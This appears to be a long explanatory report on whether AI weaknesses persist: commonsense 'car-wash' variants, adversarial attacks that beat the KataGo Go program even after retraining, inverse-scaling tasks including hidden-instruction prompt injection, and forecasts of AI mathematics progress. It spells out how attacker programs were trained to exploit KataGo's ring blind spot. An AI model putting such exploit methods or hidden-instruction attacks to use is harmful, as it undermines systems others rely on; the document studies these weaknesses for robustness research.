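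The researchers also replaced either the distance or the goal in the question and measured how much the score changed. When the new phrase contradicted the old one, changing the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as changing the goal. With a neutral phrase, it had 1.2 to 19 times as much. Because the result depends so much on the replacement phrase, Li and colleagues treat it as qualitative and rely on the distance curves instead.

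### Fresh variants of the car-wash question

To see how far the failure extends, Li and colleagues tested 14 models on everyday choices with an unstated requirement. The models did worst when something had to be at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash. They averaged 61.5% on those questions, compared with 82% to 93% on questions with other kinds of requirement, such as that the shop offers the service needed.

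A high score on such questions can be misleading, because a model that always recommends driving gets them right without considering the car. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the best answer, such as replacing a couch with a lamp that a person can carry. They define selectivity as the difference between the two rates in the table below. A model that ignores the requirement scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

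| | Chose the demanding option when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

(The human figures are somewhat flattering, because the same raters' judgments decided which questions to keep.)

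Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement but often inferred one that didn't exist. Other models had a specific weakness that the average doesn't show. GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time when something had to be at the destination. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models in this test answered "drive" 46% of the time on average.

A model's failure on one task that a child can do is weak evidence that it will fail another. GPT-5.4 had the best ClockBench score in the AI Index and Claude Opus 4.6 had the worst, according to Agarwal, but their positions were reversed on the car-wash type of question.

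Prompting can get a model to answer the original question correctly, but not reliably. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered it correctly 100 times out of 100 with a short prompt that set out a way of reasoning. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt, the success rate fell to 30% with one version of that prompt and 0% with another. Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04.

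The newest versions in their study date from July 2026. A paper from the same month, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), still includes answers from Gemini and DeepSeek that recommend walking. In one of them, the recommendation follows a remark that the question is trickier than it sounds. Nobody seems to have published results for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 on either the original question or new variants. These models probably get the original right more often, if only because their training data may include discussions of it.

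### Do developers fix only the famous example?

Many people suspect that developers patch embarrassing questions without fixing the underlying weakness. If so, a new model should get the original question right but fail on reworded or related ones. But a model could also get the original right because the training data included the answer in what people wrote about the question, or because the model has become better at that whole class of questions.

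The car-wash studies show that models still failed this kind of question months after the original went viral, but they give no evidence that developers patched the original. The six failing open models got none of their 36 car-wash answers right and 9 of 72 right on similar questions about a petrol station and a tyre shop, so the famous question was not easier for them. However, most of these models came out before the question did and could not have been patched for it. Li and colleagues warn that the viral question may have raised newer models' scores on related items, but they do not report separate scores for the original.

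The evidence on letter counting is only anecdotal. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) includes a sample in which a reasoning model was given the word "strawberrry", with an extra r, and had to count the r's. The model correctly counted four, but its output then raised the possibility that the user had meant "strawberry". The familiar spelling seems to have caused this doubt, which would happen whether or not the model had been trained to answer the usual question.

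Tests of whether models can work out what other people believe provide better evidence. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey, reports that GPT-3 failed most of the standard tests and that later models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini passed many of them, but small changes to the questions could still make the later models fail. Patching would produce this pattern, but so would picking up the standard tests from ordinary web text. The results therefore support the claim that the class of failures remains more than the claim that developers targeted the examples.

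Memorised answers, however, are unlikely to explain the rise in ClockBench scores from 13% to 67%, because ClockBench has published only a small sample of its clocks. Even if developers trained models on artificial clocks for this purpose, the models learned something that carried over to new clocks. The improvement was uneven, with lower scores on clocks showing unusual times.

In their survey, Song and colleagues sort reasoning failures into three types. Fundamental failures are intrinsic to a model's architecture and affect many tasks, limitations affect a particular domain, and robustness issues appear when small changes to a question change the result. A model that answers a question correctly only in its famous wording has a robustness issue. The car-wash failure resembles what Song and colleagues call weak inhibitory control, which they class as fundamental. Models with this weakness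 stick to a learned pattern when the situation calls for something else.

The label "fundamental" is a poor guide to how long a weakness will last. Song and colleagues also call cognitive biases fundamental, yet two of the three causes they give are biased training text and biased human ratings, and developers can change both without a new architecture. Their types describe how widespread a failure is, and a widespread failure can still come from training rather than architecture.

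A direct test of patching would compare versions of a model from before and after a question became famous. Both would answer the original question and unpublished variants of equal difficulty. If accuracy rose by 60 percentage points on the original and 10 on the variants, the improvement would be mostly specific to the famous question. Outsiders still could not tell whether the developer had deliberately targeted that question, but they would know that improvement on it was a poor guide to improvement on similar ones.

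## Go programs: a flaw that survived retraining

Researchers have run something close to this test on KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. They showed that it misjudges one rare shape, and its developer retrained it on examples of that shape. When the researchers tested the retrained program, it coped with the old attack but kept losing to new variants. KataGo plays far better than any person, so a general lack of skill can't explain these losses.

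### The game and the program

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Occasionally a group closes into a ring, with enemy stones both inside and around it. The ring's owner can often save it by capturing the stones inside before the opponent fills the ring's liberties. An amateur can usually tell who is ahead in this race by counting.

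KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, learned through self-play, training on the results of a very large number of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search uses the network to explore how the game might continue. Each step of the search is called a visit, so the number of visits measures how much the program looks ahead before it moves. The version from late 2023 needs only about 64 visits per move to play better than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on a fast home computer.

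### Training an opponent to find the flaw

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the attacker, to beat KataGo. They did not start from a theory of what KataGo would get wrong. The attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones once it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

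The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched very little, and a simple rule about passing stopped it. Wang and colleagues added the rule to KataGo and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. The new attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

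The attacker is otherwise a poor player that loses to amateurs. Its success shows the difference between average-case performance, which is how well a system does in the situations it usually meets, and worst-case performance, which is how well it does in the situation that suits it least. If $w(o)$ is KataGo's chance of beating opponent $o$, and $p(o)$ is how often that opponent turns up, the two are

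$$\text{average case} = \sum_o p(o)\,w(o), \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_o w(o).$$

If one opponent in 10,000 uses the ring attack and wins 97% of the time, KataGo's average win rate falls by about 0.01 percentage points, but its worst-case win rate is at most 3%.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. He then won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. A professional given that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Fine Art have a similar weakness.

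The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Shin won the deciding game by concentrating on territory and was not confident of winning consistently with that handicap. By contrast, an amateur using the ring attack could give KataGo a nine-stone handicap and still win, though the comparison is rough because Pelrine faced a much older version.

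### Why would a program misjudge a ring?

Wu had seen the misjudgement before the attack existed. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu recalled testing several programs in about 2020 or 2021, when the weakness first became known, and finding the same errors in all of them. Wang and colleagues did not know this when they trained their attacker, and nobody yet knew that an opponent could create such positions at will.

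Wu's explanation starts with KataGo's convolutional network. Each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a large group has to travel along it step by step. A simple method of counting liberties works when the group is a line. Each stone adds its own liberties to the totals arriving from both sides, and those totals start from zero at the ends. A ring has no ends, so the totals keep going round and count the same liberties again. After $k$ laps, a group with $L$ liberties appears to have about $kL$.

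Suppose Black's ring has six liberties, and Black needs four moves to capture the white stones inside. Black is comfortably ahead. But if the program playing Black counts every liberty three times, it gets a total of 18 and plays elsewhere. After three such moves, White has filled three liberties and needs only three more moves, while Black still needs four. Black will now lose the race, although the program still counts nine liberties.

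Wu supported this by editing positions one connection at a time. The large errors appeared when a new connection closed the ring, but not when other details changed. Wu did not consider the explanation proven, but in *Go has been un-solved*, a LessWrong forum discussion, he was more than 70% confident that the main causes were the convolutional design and the scarcity of rings in the training games. Training does little to replace a method that works in over 99.9% of positions.

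### Three attempts at a repair

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. Wu had already begun the first in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions with a ring attack under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 400 test games against a version of KataGo that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits by building its ring in a different part of the board.

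Tseng and colleagues found the same pattern in later versions. A new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from that attack to the training, but another attacker, using a larger, oblong ring, beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

They also found a flaw that does not involve rings. One attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits because KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to take a stone back but couldn't, because Go's rules forbid moves that repeat an earlier board position. KataGo made this mistake even though its network's inputs mark moves that are illegal for this reason.

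For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker at 256 visits. The team then trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits.

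For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's explanation by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which every point on the board can use information from every other point directly. They trained this program from scratch on games it played against itself. It played at about the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits, but an attacker still beat it with rings.

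| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None (2022) | Original ring attacker | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Ring positions (December 2023) | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions (May 2024) | New ring attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions (May 2024) | New ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
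| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last column gives the attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's. Anyone can match a program by using as much training compute as its developer did, since an exact copy would win half the games. Winning most games with only 5% or 10% of that compute means exploiting a specific weakness. The share is much higher for the transformer because its own training was short. The extra training that adapted the original attacker to it used about three-quarters as much compute as training the transformer did.

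Nine rounds of training plus a moderate search nearly stopped the fresh attacker, whose win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. But the training also weakened the defender's ordinary play. The final defender lost 66% of its games against the original 2022 version of KataGo, which had never trained against the attacks.

None of the defended programs met the standard Tseng and colleagues call human robustness, that a system should not make game-losing blunders an ordinarily skilled person would avoid. An amateur can almost always defeat these ring attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring.

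### Is self-play to blame?

Since the transformer failed as well, Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks are not the cause. They suspect self-play. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If both sides evaluate rings as safe, neither tries to capture one, and the error has no consequences. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training can settle on one that other opponents can exploit even though the program itself does not.

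Another experiment complicates both conclusions. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. One network was purely convolutional, and the other included some transformer layers. Each then played the original attacker 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained rings. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against the convolutional network and 24% of the time against the mixed one.

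Changing the architecture therefore seems to affect how severe the weakness is, even if it does not remove it. Self-play cannot be the only cause, because a network trained only on human games also misjudged rings. Rings are rare in both human games and self-play, which fits the second half of Wu's explanation, and self-play may do harm mainly by keeping them rare. The mixed network's result is not evidence of a cure, because Ju and colleagues tested the network only against the old attacker, which KataGo itself learned to beat with a small amount of extra training.

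If a lack of variety in the training games caused the flaw, it is a training artifact, even though it outlasted about 17 months of retraining and a change of architecture. A new mix of opponents would change the data but not the design or the goal of winning. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or using methods that maintain a population of different strategies. The first idea is difficult because finding attacks takes so much compute, 18 times as much as learning to resist them in the nine-round experiment. They tested neither idea, so the flaw could still turn out to be structural.

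### What people could and could not forecast

Nobody predicted the ring flaw from KataGo's design the way McCoy and colleagues had predicted the cipher errors. Wang and colleagues expected only that KataGo would have weak spots somewhere, because Go is too complex to play perfectly. Wu used the architecture to explain the flaw after people had seen the errors, and his explanation would have been a poor way to predict whether a transformer had the same flaw.

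Once people knew about the flaw, it was easier to predict what would happen to it, though opinions still differed. A comment in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concept, with one or two bugs that training could remove, or there might always be another exploit no matter how many problems its developer fixed. Wu saw rapid improvement in the first two months of retraining, but still thought, correctly, that the new network was probably "quite exploitable" by someone who set up the capture far enough ahead.

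The prediction covered only a general class of weakness, and the details remained unpredictable. Attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences, but each variant was new to the program. Knowing about rings also did not help predict the two-stone gift.

New attackers rediscover rings slightly less reliably than the results suggest. Six of the seven main attackers in the study by Tseng and colleagues used rings, but five of those six had started from an attacker that already used them. Only two of the seven started from an early version that had not learned the ring attack, and one of these found rings while the other found the gift.

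Published reports of new attacks on KataGo seem to stop with the May 2024 version. In 2026, KataGo's developers released their own transformer network. The analysis service AI Sensei says in *Transformers are here* that this network makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. No one seems to have published a test of it against a newly trained attacker. The earlier transformer's defeat is a reason to expect such an attacker to succeed, at least when KataGo searches little, but the new network is stronger and was trained differently.

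### Simpler games with known solutions

Recent work on other games shows that similar training can leave gaps even when the rules are simple, and that theory can sometimes predict where those gaps will be. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning strategy is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of ones. Taking two counters from the first heap leaves 1, 4 and 5, and the player who does this can then win whatever the opponent plays.

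Rules based on odd and even numbers are hard for neural networks to learn from imperfect examples. Removing a single counter turns a losing position into a winning one, so a program can't judge a position by looking at similar ones. A program learning from its own games also sees many misleading results, because it often loses from winning positions. Bei Zhou and Søren Riis therefore hypothesised in *Impartial Games* (2022) that programs trained like KataGo would struggle with Nim on large boards. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* quotes Riis as saying that such a program can become competitive and still miss the best move in many positions. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* similarly found that its program played strongly but not always perfectly in Connect Four and in Chomp, another game with a mathematical theory.

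These programs play imperfectly, which is a milder fault than losing to an opponent whom amateurs can beat. But Nim shows that a weakness can be predicted from the form of the solution, whereas the ring flaw was found only through observation and search.

### Do the results apply to language models?

There are good reasons to doubt that the Go result applies to language models. KataGo learned by playing against itself, while language models learn mainly from text by a great many people, so they may not be narrow in the same way. Most of their users are not trying to make them fail. One blunder can decide a Go game, but a person or another program can often correct a language model's mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

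Tseng and colleagues reply that Go should be one of the easier places to achieve good worst-case performance. The program's average play is far beyond human level, an opponent can only make legal moves, and resisting attacks is part of playing well. The developers also had a clear target, since people can recognise ring attacks and teach beginners to stop them. If great average strength did not bring worst-case strength in Go, it would be optimistic to expect it to do so in open-ended work, where a system can receive almost any input.

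This reply is persuasive against the idea that a model will automatically lose its blind spots once it is capable enough, but it does not show that any particular weakness in a language model will last. KataGo's developers have deliberately fixed some known weaknesses. The program's network had trouble with ladders, long zigzag chases that beginners learn early, until Wu added a conventional algorithm that works them out and passes the answer to the network. This is similar to giving a language model a tool, and it only works for a weakness that someone has already found.

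Training the original attacker required unlimited use of KataGo's network, a level of access most companies would not grant for their best language models. But the finished attack also worked on programs it had never trained against. Without any adaptation, it won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo. People who had learned the idea behind it later beat FineArt, whose code is not public.

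## Inverse scaling and competition mathematics: forecasts that a weakness would last

KataGo's blind spot survived retraining. In 2022, researchers looked for weaknesses in language models that would be even more persistent because they got worse as the models grew. If such a trend continued, it would be an unusually good reason to predict that the weakness would last. In mathematics, people expected models to improve, but slowly. Both areas have recorded trends or dated forecasts that we can now compare with what happened.

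### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger language models, trained with more computation on more text, do better at most tasks. Inverse scaling occurs when performance on a task falls as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks, with a top prize of $100,000. Contestants developed their tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then tested the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to rule out tasks that only exposed a quirk of one company's models.

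Eleven of the 99 entries won third prizes of $5,000. None won a higher prize, largely because no entry made a strong enough case that the failure would have serious real-world consequences. The tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

One winner, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt first shows ten bets with correct answers, and in all ten the good bets won and the bad bets lost. The last bet breaks this pattern. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. He plays and earns $5. The expected value of the bet is

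$$0.94 \times (-50) + 0.06 \times 5 = -46.70$$

dollars, so he was wrong to play. A model that has picked up the pattern in the examples will judge by the result and answer that he was right. The smallest models did about as well as guessing, and most larger ones did worse than that.

McKenzie and colleagues attributed inverse scaling on Hindsight Neglect and a simple algebra task to misleading examples in the prompt. They attributed it on the other nine tasks to memorised text that overrides an instruction, human mistakes in the training data, or an easier task that resembles the real one.

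### How many of the trends reversed?

Wei, Kim and colleagues (*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, 2022) ran the eleven tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest had 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. The researchers classified six tasks as U-shaped, meaning that performance fell and then rose as the models grew. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and performance on one improved at every size.

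| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a bet by its odds (Hindsight Neglect) | 47% | 20% | 45% | 88% | U-shaped |
| Round to significant figures | 41% | 38% | 27% | 60% | U-shaped |
| Recognise a valid deduction | 100% | 0% | 58% | 76% | U-shaped |
| Copy a sentence without correcting it | 93% | 73% | 77% | 83% | U-shaped |
| Give a famous quotation a new ending (Memo Trap) | 55% | 34% | 31% | 40% | U-shaped |
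| Answer a question containing "not" | 44% | 46% | 29% | 40% | U-shaped |
| Solve an equation after misleading examples | 22% | 40% | 45% | 91% | Improving |
| Use a new definition of a symbol | 72% | 65% | 57% | 44% | Inverse |
| Pick the fact that would explain an event | 50% | 50% | 36% | 37% | Inverse |
| Break a repeating pattern | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Inverse |
| Ignore an instruction hidden in the text (loss, lower is better) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |

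A U-shape can be only a partial recovery. The largest PaLM beat the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, and on three of the eleven tasks overall. But someone who saw the results for the first three sizes and predicted that the fourth would do worse again would have been clearly right only about the task with redefined symbols. So the trend was a poor basis for predicting the next model's results, even though most of the weaknesses remained.

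The few GPT-4 results that McKenzie and colleagues obtained did not fit the labels well either. GPT-4 did well at picking the explanatory fact, a task on which PaLM had shown inverse scaling. On Memo Trap, where PaLM's performance had begun to recover, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

Better prompting also removed some of the failures without any change to the models. When Wei and colleagues added one example with written-out reasoning to the prompt, the largest PaLM's score on questions containing "not" rose from 40% to 89%, and every size of PaLM got over 99% of the deductions right. These weaknesses were not structural, since a larger model of the same design or a better prompt was enough to remove them.

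### The distractor-task account

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Small models can't do either task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, so they score below chance. Large models can do the true task.

For questions with two possible answers, this can be written as

$$\text{accuracy} = t + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)(1-d)$$

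where $t$ is the share of questions on which the model does the true task, and $d$ is the share of the remaining questions on which it does the distractor. It guesses on the rest. An invented small model with $t = d = 0$ scores 50%. A medium one with $t = 0.05$ and $d = 0.7$ scores 19%, and a large one with $t = 0.85$ and $d = 0.9$ scores 86%. PaLM's results on Hindsight Neglect look much like this.

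Other tasks fit Wei and colleagues' account less well. The smallest PaLM copied 93% of the faulty sentences correctly, so it was not guessing. Its perfect score on deductions may mean only that it tended to answer "Yes", which was the right answer to every question in that set. Wei and colleagues call their account speculative and did not test it. The account also doesn't give the model size at which $t$ starts to rise, which is needed to predict whether a weakness will last.

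McKenzie and colleagues thought inverse scaling would probably continue for prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in text that the model is only supposed to process. They reasoned that language models receive instructions and other text in the same form, and that larger models are better at following instructions, including hidden ones. But they added that training which marks the different parts of the input could reduce the problem, so their forecast applied to models trained in the usual way.

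Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems, by 66% to 42% on average. Selection accounts for part of that gap, because these problems were chosen for the smaller models' advantage on them. The weakness now seems scattered over a minority of questions, which makes it harder to describe as a class.

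### The MATH forecasts

In August 2021, the best model solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions without multiple-choice answers. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the benchmark, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score each June for the next four years. They expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress.

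The result for June 2022 was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). Progress that the forecasters had expected to take four years took less than one. By 2025, models scored over 97% on a selection of 500 MATH problems.

The 2022 score came from Minerva, a Google model that appeared on the day the forecast was due. If Minerva had appeared a day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. A single dated forecast can therefore be a misleading measure of how well people understood the trend. But other evidence also suggests that forecasters expected too little progress. Steinhardt had paid another group, Samotsvety, to forecast the 2026 score, and Minerva's 50.3% was already near the 75th percentile of their range for that year.

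The next forecast was more accurate. In July 2022, Steinhardt listed the changes that might raise the score, including larger models, more mathematical training data and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated the effect of each. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a score of 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of this forecast. Steinhardt had overlooked that larger models would also train on more general data, but had identified most of the sources of improvement. One success proves little, but the method has an advantage over extending a line through old scores because it accounts for what developers are likely to do next.

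These forecasts applied only to models without calculators or code. Soon after the 2023 deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool for running code, so a forecast that allowed such tools would have had to be much higher.

### Experts, superforecasters and the Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares AI experts with superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events in many fields. Both groups were among the 169 participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

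| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The Brier score is one way to score a forecast. For an event that happens, it is $(1-f)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast probability, so lower is better. On the IMO question, superforecasters score 0.95 and experts 0.84, both much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score.

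When each group's probabilities for the four rows are multiplied together, the experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters'. The four questions are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would get all of them wrong, so this ratio is weaker evidence for the experts' view than it would be if they were independent. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had resolved, which covered subjects from AI to climate technology.

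Forecasts made closer to the event were also too low. As late as June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao thought that IMO problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time, and prediction markets put the chance of gold that year below 20%, under slightly stricter rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* reports that an experimental OpenAI model then solved five of the six problems without tools. Tao and the markets seem to have assumed that a model would need training on Olympiad proofs, with experts marking every step. They may have been right that this approach was impractical, but OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model instead.

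### From competition problems to open ones

Forecasters expected AI to take even longer on problems that nobody had solved. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveyed 339 experts, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar reward. The forecast works out to about 6% a year over 15 years, if the chance is the same every year.

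It took less than one. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* calls this the first prominent open problem that AI solved autonomously. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that a month earlier, the mathematician Thomas Bloom had listed the problem among Erdős's ten best to show that not all of Erdős's problems were trivial.

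In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. It used about 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was doing closely related research with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, questioned whether OpenAI had used a direction it learned about from their work.

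OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that waves can focus very intensely only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than in the worst case. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a computer-checked version in Lean the next day. The proof covers every dimension, whereas mathematicians had previously proved local smoothing only in two dimensions, in 2019. It also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that the same announcement included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption on which hundreds of papers in computer science and other fields rely.

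Then came Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. There had been warnings. In August, Anthropic had published a partial result that Claude found when asked to work on the hypothesis, and on 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Forecasts still put the full proof years away:

- Tao speculated 35 days before the announcement that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.
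- The forecasting site Metaculus pointed to 2035 just before the proof, and to the 2040s as recently as July. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date.
- Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI.

People who knew about the weaker result could not tell from it how far away the stronger one was. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted by Hindustan Times, had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime, and found the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

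A few people did better, but correct predictions are easy to find afterwards. In July, someone posting as Myk predicted that the hypothesis would fall on 21 November, the day the independent checkers confirmed the proof. The same post predicted that Gödel's theorem would fall in February 2027. Forecasters can also overreact. Within a week of the Riemann proof, prediction markets raised the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thought that 5% had been too low but that the jump was too large.

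### Forecasts of weakness that came true

Predicting a weakness in AI can be right, even though it was a mistake in mathematics. Steinhardt's forecasters also predicted how well image classifiers would recognise pictures altered to mislead them. They expected 70.4% accuracy by June 2022, but progress was somewhat slower. This weakness resembles KataGo's, since both concern performance against an opponent rather than average performance.

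A narrower forecast about mathematics also proved correct. In *How many problems solved by AI*, Metaculus asked how many problems on FrontierMath Open Problems, an official list of unsolved problems, would be marked as solved by AI on 1 May 2026. The 118 forecasters gave a 29.3% chance to two and 8.1% to more than two, which left about 63% for one or none, the correct answer. OpenAI announced the Erdős result 19 days later, so a correct forecast of weakness can soon be outdated.

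In January 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Its author later decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but found on closer reading that the case was more ambiguous.

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive signs of a bias towards expecting faster progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a hacking test. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents relied on how hard the test looked instead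 of extending the existing trend. That would be much the same mistake that users make when they judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people.

### Are sudden jumps real?

Forecasting would be harder if abilities appeared without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They say that extrapolating from the smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability.

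Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps were artifacts of the scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and one error makes the answer wrong. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, its chance of solving the problem is $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy per step | Ten-step problems solved | Fifty-step problems solved |
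|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.85 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 36% |

Across the table, accuracy per step rises by 18 percentage points, while the share of ten-step problems solved rises by 71. The jump looks more sudden for longer problems. A model with 0.90 accuracy per step solves almost no fifty-step problems, while one with 0.98 solves more than a third of them.

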